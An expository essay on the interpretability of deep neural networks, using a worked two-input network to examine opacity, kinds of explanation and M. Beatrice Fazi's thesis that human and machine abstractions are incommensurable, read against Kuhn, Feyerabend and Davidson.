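# Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Whether Human and Machine Reasoning Share a Common Measure

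## How a deep network computes and what explaining it could mean

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple numerical units. Programmers choose the number of units and how they connect, and training on many examples then sets the strength of each connection. These networks recognise speech and handwriting, flag card payments as possible fraud and play the board game Go better than any human champion. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are deep networks trained on text to predict and produce language.

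The makers of a network can look at every number inside it, but they often cannot restate those numbers as reasons of the kind one person gives another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to training: people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The field of explainable AI grew up around this problem, which is both practical and philosophical. Doctors, regulators and people refused a service want to know why a system produced its result. The philosophical question is whether human and machine reasoning have enough in common for anyone to restate one in terms of the other. Philosophers call the lack of a common measure incommensurability.

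### Units, weights and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the simplest and perhaps most common of these functions, max(0, z), which leaves a sum z as it is if it is positive and otherwise turns it into zero.

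The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that encode the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the result. The layers in between are called "hidden" only because their values are neither input nor result. For any given input, the pattern of numbers in a hidden layer is the network's internal representation of that input at that layer. The kink in max(0, z) makes depth useful, because if every unit only computed a weighted sum, the whole stack would be equivalent to one large weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing.

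Training begins with small random weights. The program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backward through the layers to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more examples. A language model's examples don't need to be labeled by hand, because the next word in the text is the right answer. Nobody specifies at any stage what a particular unit should represent.

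A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to detect and use. In older systems people designed features by hand, but networks learn them automatically during training, which Jurafsky and Martin count among their main advantages. Barez and colleagues recount early inspections of an image network, AlexNet, which found that its first layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. In networks trained on text, researchers found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though no one had designed them to do so.

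### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either off (0) or on (1), and its output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. The task is famous because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single simple unit cannot do it: if one plots the four possible inputs on a chart, no straight line separates the two that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. Two hidden units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin present this solution, which follows Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

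h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

When both inputs are off, h1 is 0 and h2 is max(0, −1) = 0, so the output is 0. When exactly one input is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is max(0, 0) = 0, so the output is 1. When both are on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | u = h1 + h2 | v = h1 − h2 | −u/2 + 3v/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
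| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden unit h1 equals the number of active inputs, and the hidden unit h2 rises above zero only when both inputs are on. Anyone could therefore do what the whole network does by counting the active inputs and subtracting two if both are on.

The right-hand columns of the table describe the same network in other coordinates. They replace h1 and h2 with their sum, u, and their difference, v, and the output becomes −u/2 + 3v/2. The results agree in all four cases, but most of the meaning is lost. The difference v can still be read as "at least one input is on", but u takes the values 0, 1, 1, 3 and has no everyday name, and nobody would express "exactly one" as "minus half of u plus one and a half times v". This is more than a change of notation, because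 u and v are never negative, so a further layer of units could hold exactly these values.

The rewriting destroys no information, because half of u + v gives back h1 and half of u − v gives back h2. But the count of active inputs is now spread across u and v, so a person who inspected them one at a time would miss it. This is an example of distributed representation, which *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) defines as the encoding of features in the joint state of a group of units. Each unit supplies one coordinate, which need not mean anything by itself. Units in real networks often seem to have no single meaning. For example, researchers have found units that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars, and they call such units polysemantic.

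According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), changing a network's coordinates leaves its visible behaviour the same as long as no function like max(0, z) comes in between. Such functions push training somewhat towards units with a meaning of their own, but mixed units remain. Even when a person can name a pattern, that is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which random combinations of units yielded coherent patterns about as often as single trained units did.

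Even where the units have readable meanings, there may be too many ways to read them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same "exactly one" task. They then searched it exhaustively for circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that reproduce the function perfectly when run alone, and found 85. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways of labelling its units as logic gates ("and", "or" and so on) that fitted the units' values. That makes about 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

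In networks trained on a single logic gate, the median number of readings rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, although training one network on several gates at once lowered the number. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few small layers alone. They grant that big networks trained on rich data might behave differently. Having so many readings is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the one description that the network really follows, but they leave open whether it matters to someone who only wants an explanation that predicts well.

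### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who cannot follow how it works. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook treat opacity as depending on what someone wants to know about a system and what they already know, so the same program can be opaque to its users and clear to its developers.

In 2016, the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi takes up in *Beyond Human* (2021). The first is secrecy, when a company or state withholds its algorithm, often to protect a commercial advantage. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch of scale and style between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of variables and the way people reason and interpret meaning.

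In principle, a court or statute can remedy secrecy by forcing disclosure, and people who cannot read code can learn to or hire someone who can. Neither remedy resolves the mismatch. An expert engineer with the complete weights of a published model may still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another. So only this kind of opacity raises the question of whether people and networks share a common measure.

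A network's scale and its style of computation are separate obstacles to explaining it. Networks have millions or billions of weights, and better tools and more time should help with that quantity. The variable u is hard to explain purely because of style. It is a single number with only four cases to consider, yet no good word describes it.

### What a request for an explanation may seek

An office could use the two-input network to screen a form on which each applicant may claim one of two allowances. The inputs are the form's two tick boxes, and an output of 1 sends the claim forward while 0 rejects it. An applicant ticks both boxes, receives a rejection and asks why. Four different answers would all be true.

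A clerk could answer with the calculation 2 − 2·1 = 0, which is exact and complete. For a large network, the equivalent answer would contain billions of multiplications, and Fazi notes that merely writing them out would hardly amount to understanding, even for someone who could carry them out.

The applicant might instead want to know what caused the output. Both boxes were ticked, which raised h2 above zero, and the weight of −2 on h2 cancelled the count. A causal answer also covers what would have happened otherwise; if one box had been blank, the output would have been 1. The process that gave h2 its weight is an earlier cause. In a large network, researchers usually have to intervene to establish causes. Barez and colleagues use the term mechanistic interpretability only for work that switches off or alters some internal part of a network and observes how the output changes.

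Explaining the result could also mean giving the reasons that justify it. Here, the reason is that the scheme allows one allowance per person and this applicant claimed two. Nothing in the network corresponds to that rule or to whether it is fair, and the network would do the same arithmetic even if the rule were bad.

The cause of a network's output may not justify that output at all. Kästner and Crook describe an example involving CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with a word such as "phone" on an object such as an apple, CLIP classified the object by the word. Kästner and Crook point out that identifying the label as the influential part of the picture would not have explained why the writing influenced CLIP more than the fruit did. Researchers found the explanation inside the model, where some units were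 sensitive to both images and text.

Finally, the applicant may want an account that lets them act or object. It could tell them to clear one of the boxes and send the form again, or that the scanner had registered a smudge as a second tick, which is a ground for complaint. Counterfactual explanations, one family of methods, provide the first kind of answer by working out which changes to the input would have led to the outcome the person wanted. Such an answer can be entirely adequate without including anything about h1 and h2.

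### Transparency, faithfulness and accounts after the fact

A system is transparent when people can access its actual workings in a form they can follow. The table above does this for the two-input network. An explanation is an account that someone gives to make a result or a system understandable, and it may or may not show how the system works. The sociologist Elena Esposito also distinguishes explanation from transparency. The advice to clear a box is an explanation that doesn't make anything transparent. A printout of a billion weights gives access to a network's workings but doesn't make the network transparent, because nobody can follow it.

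Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the result. If the clerk had told the applicant that the budget had run out, the explanation would have been easy to understand but wholly unfaithful. Researchers who study circuits use a narrower, measurable definition, which Méloux and colleagues cite. They measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour and how little the parts left out of the circuit matter.

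Many explanations of deep networks are post-hoc, meaning that a separate process generates them after the network has produced its result. Highlighting methods score the parts of an input by their influence on the output, so they show which parts matter but not how the network computes the result from them. Stand-in methods fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour. In the well-known technique LIME, this model is a weighted sum of input features, and Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge which of two rival classifiers is better.

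Near the rejected claim, where both boxes have ticks, the formula 2 − x1 − x2 would be a good stand-in for the network. It agrees with the network on every form with at least one tick, and it correctly implies that the applicant should remove a tick. But for an empty form it gives 2, where the network gives 0. It also subtracts the count of ticks, where the network adds it, and has nothing corresponding to h2, the separate correction for double ticks. Kästner and Crook object more generally that LIME and counterfactual explanations do not reveal how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or allow anyone to predict how the model will behave in new circumstances.

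### Two positions

Fazi holds that explaining deep networks is a problem of representation. People and networks form abstractions in different ways and on different grounds, with no common standard for measuring one against the other. There may therefore be no way to translate the network's terms into human ones.

The sociologists Christian Borch, Bo Hee Min and Elena Esposito start with the exchange between a person and a machine. They think researchers should study explanation as something that people and machines do together.

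## The argument that explaining deep networks is a problem of representation

Fazi published *Beyond Human* before chatbots made language models widely known. She opposes the long habit of judging machine intelligence by how well it imitates people, which she traces to Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game". Fazi uses "abstract" to mean forming a general category from particular cases. She calls the way machines do this "algorithmic thought", and she thinks philosophers should study it without treating it as a copy of human thought. Explaining a network then becomes a problem of representation in a literal sense, because someone has to present the network's abstractions again to a human mind.

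### The argument in steps

Fazi writes in continuous prose and does not number her claims. Her argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A deep network forms its own abstractions from data, and nobody specifies them in advance.
2. These abstractions are specific to computation. A person would not have formed them and could not have done so.
3. Explaining a network's result to someone means representing its abstractions to that person, which is an act of communication.
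4. Two parties can share an abstraction only if they have experience in common.
5. People and computing machines have no experience in common.

Conclusion: explanation runs into a failure of translation, because no common standard measures the network's abstractions against human ones.

Fazi supports the first two premises with cases from computing and statistics. She states the fourth and fifth in consecutive sentences without arguing for either, although the conclusion depends on them most.

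### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a board to control territory. AlphaGo had learned from millions of moves by past players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, and within days it was stronger than any person. DeepMind described it in 2017 as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

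Fazi takes this description seriously but objects to DeepMind's word "superhuman" because it places the program further along a human scale. She prefers "non-human" or "inhuman". She considers the program independent of people because neither its moves nor the games it learned from came from them.

DeepMind's engineers did, however, give the program the rules of Go, including what counts as winning. Fazi also mentions in a footnote that deep learning is only part of AlphaGo Zero. The network calculates two functions, one that rates the possible moves and one that estimates who will win from a given position, and a larger program whose design is known uses the results. Any Go player understands what these outputs stand for, but nobody specified how the network gets to them from an arrangement of stones. The first premise is therefore true of the steps between the position and the outputs,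 but not of the problem or the form of the answer.

### The handwritten zero

Programmers find it very hard to write rules for recognising a handwritten digit, because no formal description covers all the ways people draw one. Deep learning removes the need for such rules by training the network on thousands of scans of handwritten zeros, labelled as zeros. According to Fazi, a person might see that a zero resembles a vertical oval, whereas the network detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, held as tables of numbers. She concludes that a human could not have abstracted the network's representations, and that the network arrives at the concept of zero by entirely computational means.

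The contrast is uneven because it compares a person's finished description with a network's raw input. Human sight also begins with light and dark, and few people could say how they get from there to an oval. A network also moves beyond pixels, as the early inspections of AlexNet showed and as Fazi acknowledges in another footnote. If a unit in the digit network responded to closed curves, at least one step on its route to "zero" would have an ordinary name, but only inspecting the trained network could show whether such a unit exists. The example makes it easy to picture the second premise, that people could not have formed the network's abstractions, but does not establish it.

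### Breiman's two cultures

Fazi's third source is a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who divided his field into two cultures. Both treat nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. To predict a river's level from rainfall, a traditional statistician assumes a simple mechanism, such as each millimetre of rain raising the river by a fixed amount, and estimates that amount from past records. The assumption may be wrong, but each term in the model is meant to describe something about the river. A modeller in the second culture, which Breiman recommended, lets an algorithm find whatever function best predicts the level, without asking whether its inner steps match anything in the soil or the water. Breiman wrote that the aim is accurate information, not interpretability.

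Fazi takes this further than Breiman did. She says that abstraction in traditional statistics reduces a complicated world to a model that people can understand. In machine learning, the model no longer has to be understandable, and it becomes a second black box alongside nature's. Abstraction then no longer serves to describe or explain.

Her reading helps explain why opacity is so common in deep learning. Engineers who aim only for accurate predictions have no assurance that anyone will understand the steps in between. But Breiman's contrast concerns what modellers aim for, so it does not show that those steps must be unintelligible. A network built purely to predict the river might contain a quantity that rises through wet weeks and falls through dry ones, which a hydrologist would recognise as soil moisture. The contrast does reveal a separate limit on explanation, which is that even someone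 who understood every step of the network might learn little about the river, because the two need not work alike.

### From different abstractions to a failure of translation

The argument so far concerns only how networks work. Fazi extends it to explanation with the claim that people can express and share abstractions only where the communicator and the receiver have a common experience. People and machines have no such experience in common, she says, so their abstractions are incommensurable. She borrows the term from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend and, like them, denies that incommensurability rules out comparison.

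She also takes from Kuhn a distinction between translation and interpretation. Translating a term means finding its equivalent in another language, while interpreting it only means making it intelligible, which may be possible even where no equivalent exists. The variable u in the two-input network is a small example. It has no name, but one sentence can describe it as the number of ticked boxes, plus one more if both are ticked.

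Fazi thinks that research on explainable AI confuses the two. Her main example is a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. As quoted in *The Explainability Turn* (Berry, 2023), the programme was meant to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners, without a loss of performance. Fazi describes a plan to develop techniques that yield interpretable models and to pair these with interfaces that hold explanatory dialogues with users. Individual projects ranged from building networks out of smaller, more easily understood modules to borrowing ideas from the psychology of human expertise.

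She objects that the programme tries to bring what lies beyond human knowledge back into human representation. The representations it looks for may be useful only to people, since the machine can operate without them. She adds that researchers have no obvious way yet to design a system that explains itself, and do not agree on what such an explanation should represent.

The last point is fair, since people do confuse many different aims under the word "explanation". But the fact that only people need an explanation seems a weak objection to it, because explanations are for people. Engineers who build modular networks from parts that people can follow are also changing which abstractions the networks form, rather than trying to translate them. They could succeed even if Fazi is right about existing networks.

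Fazi ends by adapting a 1993 warning by the political theorist Langdon Winner that scholars who opened the black box of technology might find it empty. She suggests that explainable AI risks finding nothing to translate, because a human representation was never possible. She leaves open whether giving serious speculative attention to these systems' incommensurable operations would be enough to arrive at a shared account of what a successful explanation is.

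Fazi hedges elsewhere too. She writes that no adequate human representations of these procedures exist "at present", and that a satisfactory translation between incommensurable things is "difficult or even impossible". These phrases fit two different theses. The first is that people lack adequate representations for now, in which case better theory and tools might remove the obstacle. Fazi herself says that a mathematical foundation for deep learning could help programmers interpret a network's choices. The second is that machines have no human life to draw on, which will remain an obstacle however much the theory improves. AlphaGo Zero, the handwritten zero and Breiman's paper support the first thesis, but Fazi needs the premise about common experience to support the second.

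### Shared experience or shared objects

Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, give a less demanding account of communication. They say that to communicate a concept is to link different encodings of it, held in different devices or brains, through a shared dictionary of symbols. Such a dictionary can emerge even between different kinds of beings, if they are in the same medium and observe the same things independently. They leave aside most questions about explaining networks to people, which they think would take a shared language as well as a dictionary. But they say people and trained networks can easily share some concepts, such as the location of a pixel in an image.

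By this standard, a Go player and AlphaGo Zero have plenty in common, because they share the board, the legal moves and the definition of a win. If the program's estimate of its chances drops sharply after a move, the player can connect the drop to a particular arrangement of stones. The player can do this without knowing what it is like to be the program, or whether it is like anything at all.

Part of Achille and Soatto's analysis supports Fazi. They warn that a shared symbol does not guarantee a shared concept. Photographs labelled "kitchen" would fit the concepts "indoors", "furniture" and "white stuff" equally well, so the label alone does not show which concept a network has learned. Testing helps, but no finite test is conclusive. A machine that has continued the decimals of π correctly so far might still get the next digit wrong. Achille and Soatto therefore hold that people can only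 presume that a machine has understood a concept until a result shows otherwise.

They compare this to a teacher, who can never observe a pupil's understanding directly and has to set a test. If the same doubt arises between two people, it cannot be what separates people from machines. Fazi could reply that teacher and pupil have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, which make a wild misunderstanding much less likely. That seems right, but it shows only that common experience helps communication, and her argument holds only if communication requires it.

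The example of bats shows where the requirement does hold. Pavone and Plebe (2021), in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, accept Fazi's thesis and extend it from machines to other species. They write that people can understand through physics how bats find their way by echoes, but cannot imagine or share that kind of perception. They offer the bat in support of the thesis, but it also shows how much people can explain without common experience. Zoologists can say what a bat detects, how it detects it, and what it does as a result.

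To "share an abstraction" can mean to have it in the way its owner has it, or to know what it responds to and what it leads to. Sharing an abstraction in the first sense may well require common experience. But a doctor who asks why a network flagged a scan wants to know what in the scan the network responded to and how that led to the result. The fourth premise is plausible only in the first sense, which matters less to the doctor.

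### Difference of origin and difference of content

Networks certainly acquire their abstractions differently from people. Pavone and Plebe note that brains conduct electricity through ions because living tissue cannot use metals and semiconductors. They add that backpropagation, the method that trains deep networks, came from the mathematics of minimising functions, not from neuroscience, and that networks have performed worse when researchers have tried to imitate biological learning more closely.

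All of this concerns how abstractions arise and what carries them. Whether the abstractions themselves differ is a separate question, because two very different processes can produce the same distinction. Fazi touches on this when she remarks that people say an aeroplane "flies", though they know that aircraft and birds take off in profoundly different ways. Her comparison also counts against her, because one theory of aerodynamics covers both despite their different origins, materials and mechanisms, and engineers can measure the lift on either in the same units.

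Better evidence for a difference of content comes from what a given kind of network can represent. Achille and Soatto prove that a feed-forward network, one that passes numbers through its layers once and never loops back, cannot hold the concept "even number" if it receives each number as a single quantity. For example, if a network is made of the function max(0, z), its output plotted against the input is a line with a finite number of kinks, so it can cross the threshold between "even" and "odd" only a finite number of times. After the last crossing, the network gives every number the same answer, although whole numbers continue to alternate between even and odd. A network that repeats a step can avoid this limit, for example by counting down from the number to zero and flipping a switch at each count.

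A feed-forward network could correctly classify every number up to a thousand as even or odd and still have a different concept of "even" from the person who trained it. No test within that range would reveal the difference. This supports Fazi's suspicion that matching results can hide a mismatch. But people can still explain the network's concept exactly in ordinary words, by saying that its category agrees with "even" up to a certain number and stops alternating after it.

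Fazi also claims that people could not have formed a network's abstractions themselves, but people can still understand an idea they could not have arrived at unaided. Many students learn calculus from a textbook, for example, though they could not have invented it. Pavone and Plebe report a medical case in which scientists trained a network to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. The network outperformed a panel of specialists by drawing on several factors, including the patient's sex. Nobody had noticed that the retinas of men and women differ, and the finding led researchers to investigate how and why they do. The visual signs were new to people, but the category the network extracted from them, sex, was already very familiar.

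### Models trained on human text

AlphaGo Zero is close to an ideal case for Fazi because none of its training data came from human play, but language models are much less favourable. People wrote most of the text from which these models learn, and they wrote about their own lives and surroundings. At each step of training, the right answer is a word that some writer chose. A model lowers its loss by learning distinctions that help predict these choices, and the writers were often making the same distinctions themselves. AlphaGo Zero is independent of people in both its outputs and its training inputs, whereas a language model can be independent only in its outputs. A language model also starts out with a stock of common symbols, which Achille and Soatto say two parties need to develop.

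The objection has limits. The model takes in and produces human words, but in between it works on long lists of numbers, and nothing guarantees that the patterns in these numbers match human concepts. Denson, a media theorist who disagrees with Fazi on much else, grants in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that this processing radically transforms the text. He says the beliefs of the original writers can hardly be said to connect to the sentences that a model generates. Training on human text therefore makes shared concepts more likely but doesn't prove that any particular internal feature is one.

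Fazi gives a stronger reply in later work. *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024) describes a language model as making its own "representational reality", an imperfect but stable whole made up of distributed representations. The model has no access to the things that words stand for. It relates words to other words, and these relations are its only world. *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (Fazi, 2025) applies this to conversation with chatbots. People and models exchange tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but not necessarily meanings. On this view, human text is raw material, much as pixels were for the digit network, and a model trained on it can still organise it in a way that no person would.

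Denson quotes one of her 2024 examples, in which a model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare" but will not relate either word to childhood summers by the Mediterranean. He wonders how much this shows. A model trained on enough literature from the region might be as good as most English or Italian speakers at associating the words with such summers, since most of those speakers did not grow up there.

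Whoever is right about the sea, the example does not show that people cannot understand a model, because it concerns something that people have and the model lacks. Fazi would need a case in which the model has something that people lack and cannot learn. Her 2024 and 2025 articles allow for such cases but do not provide one.

Her later account is also hard to reconcile with the premise about common experience. If a word's content in a language model is its place among other words, then that content does not depend on experience, and researchers can study it by mapping the relations between words. They could then compare the map with the relations that people recognise between the same words. Fazi could answer that the comparison leaves out part of human meaning, which involves more than relations between words, but this omission would again concern human meaning rather than the model.

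By 2025 Fazi had moved away from the bleakest version of her conclusion, that there may be nothing to translate. She writes that she never meant to deny that comparison is possible, only to say that it is difficult and necessary, and that the crux is not untranslatability as such. She insists on the difference in standing between living beings and mechanisms. She now distinguishes the machine's world, the human world, and a third that the two would share. Her analogy is a visit by extraterrestrials, with whom people would have to construct a common space while accepting that the visitors' own reality remained alien. An explanation could belong to that third world.

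### Who took up the thesis and who resisted it

Pavone and Plebe adopted the thesis within a year, in the computer science journal *Algorithms*. They reuse the examples of the handwritten zero and AlphaGo Zero and follow Fazi's wording closely, so their agreement on those points adds little independent support. Their own contributions are the biology and the practical conclusion that the lack of an explanation for why deep learning works so well should not by itself stop people from using it. They argue that incommensurable systems may even be valuable because they differ from people, just as the sonar of bats inspired a new technique for interpreting radar images of the ground below the surface. Fazi does not go so far. She treats transparency as a matter of accountability, because these systems make decisions that affect millions of people.

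Berry, who works at the same university as Fazi but does not cite her in this article, reached a similar diagnosis from European data protection law. If the law entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision, someone has to represent that decision to them, which Berry calls "a representational challenge". Berry also questions the assumption that every computation can be translated into terms that people understand. But the difficulties Berry describes come mostly from the systems' complexity and the audience's limited knowledge. Partial explanations that omit some of the detail are therefore still possible, though Berry warns that a simplified account may persuade people without making anything transparent to them. Berry's account supports Fazi's description of the problem more than her reasons for thinking it so deep.

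Denson holds that there is only one world and that generative AI intervenes in it, so he resists the idea that a language model has a world of its own. He develops this position from the philosopher Donald Davidson's attack on the idea of separate conceptual schemes.

Another criticism concerns the effects of talking about AI in this way. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford examine the habit of pairing claims of "superhuman" accuracy with an admission that nobody can fully explain the results. In their subtitle, they connect this habit to power without responsibility. Fazi rejects the word "superhuman", but the second half of the pairing applies to her closing suggestion, which a company could cite as a reason for not explaining its system's decisions. Fazi herself demands that people ask whose rationality is to be the standard before they hold such models rationally accountable.

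## What incommensurability means and whether it applies to networks

Incommensurability began as a term in geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and diagonal of a square have no such unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces this idea to Euclid's *Elements*.

To prove that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, suppose that they do, and that the largest one fits n times into the side and m times into the diagonal. Then m and n cannot both be even, because a unit twice as long would also fit. By Pythagoras' theorem m² = 2n², so m² is even and m must be even. If m = 2k, then 4k² = 2n², so n² = 2k², which makes n even as well. This contradicts the fact that m and n cannot both be even, so there is no common unit.

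We can still compare the two lengths despite the proof. If the side is 5 parts long, the diagonal is about 7. If the side is 70 parts long, the diagonal is 99, to within a hundredth of a part, and finer divisions shrink the error as much as we like. The lengths lack only an exact common measure. Mathematicians eventually dealt with that by widening the concept of number to include irrational numbers such as √2. Feyerabend recalled the physicist Niels Bohr telling him that physicists had moved from classical to quantum mechanics in the same way, by extending old concepts in ways that kept some of their properties but not others.

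### Feyerabend and Kuhn in 1962

Feyerabend and Kuhn both applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories in 1962. Feyerabend made a logical claim that a theory determines the meaning of its terms, including those scientists use to report observations. "The ball fell down" meant to an Aristotelian that impetus had pushed the ball towards its natural place, but to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. A prediction from one theory therefore cannot strictly agree with or contradict a prediction from the other, even when the words are the same, and nobody can deduce the old theory from the new one. Feyerabend used "incommensurable" only for this lack of logical relations, and only between universal theories, which have consequences for everything that exists.

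He thought scientists could still test such theories against each other. His main example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein predicted its statistical pattern from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, and observations confirmed the prediction. Classical thermodynamics could not explain the pattern. Scientists could therefore favor the molecular theory without a neutral language for comparing the two.

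Kuhn used "incommensurability" more broadly. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he wrote that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution disagree about which problems matter, attach different meanings to the same words, and "practice their trades in different worlds". Many of Newton's contemporaries, for example, rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract one another, and followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain this.

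The remark about worlds caused the most trouble, and Kuhn admitted that he could not explain it further. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds an unresolved tension in the book. Kuhn sometimes writes that scientists see the same world differently, but elsewhere he seems ready to give up the idea of a world beyond what they see and believe.

### Kuhn's narrower version

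Over the next three decades, Kuhn dropped most of these claims or treated them as separate issues. According to Sankey, Kuhn restricted incommensurability to differences of meaning in a middle phase, and finally held that translation fails only for small clusters of terms defined in terms of one another. Kuhn said he had never meant to claim more than "some difference in some meanings of some words". Sankey replies that this was far from obvious in 1962.

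The word "planet" is one of Kuhn's examples. In Ptolemy's astronomy the planets circle the earth, and the sun is one of them. In Copernicus's astronomy the sun is a star, the planets circle it, and the earth is one of them. Both count Mars as a planet.

Kuhn used what he called the no-overlap principle to explain why one vocabulary cannot hold both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's concepts of a planet. Two terms for natural kinds may not share members unless one kind includes the other, as "mammal" includes "dog". Both concepts include Mars, but only Ptolemy's includes the sun and only Copernicus's includes the earth. Scientists attach laws to kinds, so anyone who placed Mars in both kinds would have to expect it to circle both the earth and the sun.

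Even so, both theories predict where Mars will appear on a given night, and an astronomer can check both predictions with the same instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these predictions are fully commensurable. Feyerabend did not count this as a case of incommensurability, because a theory of the planets is not universal.

An obvious objection is that the last few paragraphs explained both meanings of "planet" in modern English. Kuhn answered it with the distinction between translation and interpretation that Fazi later borrowed. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), he wrote that interpreting an older theory in a later language is both possible and essential, while translating it is neither. By translation he meant something almost mechanical, and *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes a manual for it that lists which strings of words can replace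 which without turning a truth into a falsehood. Someone who reads an explanation of Ptolemy's "planet" instead learns an additional word, with its own rules, and has to keep it apart from the modern one. A historian who does this for a whole cluster of terms becomes bilingual. Kuhn thought that no principle prevents this, and that with enough imagination and effort a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another.

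Kuhn's account of how students learn Newton's terms shows what the effort involves. Teachers use almost no definitions. They show or describe situations and state laws about them at the same time. Children, like Aristotelians, take a thrown ball as the standard case of forced motion and a falling stone as motion without force. For a Newtonian, a force acts on both, and only steady motion in a straight line is free of force. Kuhn still remembered the lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to rid students of the old intuition. Students then learn "mass" together with the law that force equals mass times acceleration, because the law gives them a way to measure mass. They cannot properly learn "force" without "mass", or "mass" without "force".

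Kuhn also accepted that two people can use the same terms correctly while relying on quite different criteria. He compared them to people whose maps use different coordinate systems. The maps give different coordinates for Chicago, but they locate the same city as long as both preserve the relative distances between places.

The comparison fits the two-input network well, because replacing h1 and h2 with u and v multiplies every distance between the network's internal states by √2 and so keeps the relative distances the same. The two descriptions are like two maps of one country, although h1 and h2 are easy to interpret and u is not. Incommensurability in Kuhn's sense would require a difference in structure, so unfamiliar coordinates alone are not enough.

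### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

The best-known attack on the idea is Davidson's (1973) lecture *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Davidson argues against conceptual relativism, the view that reality is relative to a conceptual scheme, so that what counts as real in one scheme may not in another.

Davidson first ties schemes to languages. People have different schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other, so speakers of French and English can share a scheme. He then asks whether anyone could make sense of a total failure of translation, in which no significant range of sentences in one language could be translated into the other.

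It is hard to say what would make something untranslatable a language. Davidson wants to argue that nothing untranslatable counts as a language, not just stipulate it, so he looks for a criterion that does not depend on translation. The writers he criticises suggest two: that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.

Saying that a language organises the world does not show that it could be untranslatable, because one can organise only a collection of things. A person told to organise a closet, but not the shoes and shirts in it, would not know what to do. A language that organises the world must sort the objects in it, and anyone who can tell that it does so must already pick out many of the same objects, which is enough to begin translating.

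The idea that a conceptual scheme fits the evidence also fails. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson doubts that anyone understands what truth is in another language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test, which requires a theory of truth for German, stated in English, to yield results such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Here, "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that nobody could identify a wholly untranslatable language.

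Davidson also considers indirect translation. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians to translate Plutonian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating. If the Saturnians seemed to say that they were, the English speakers might doubt their own translation of Saturnian. The same doubt would arise about a language model used to translate another network's internal states into English.

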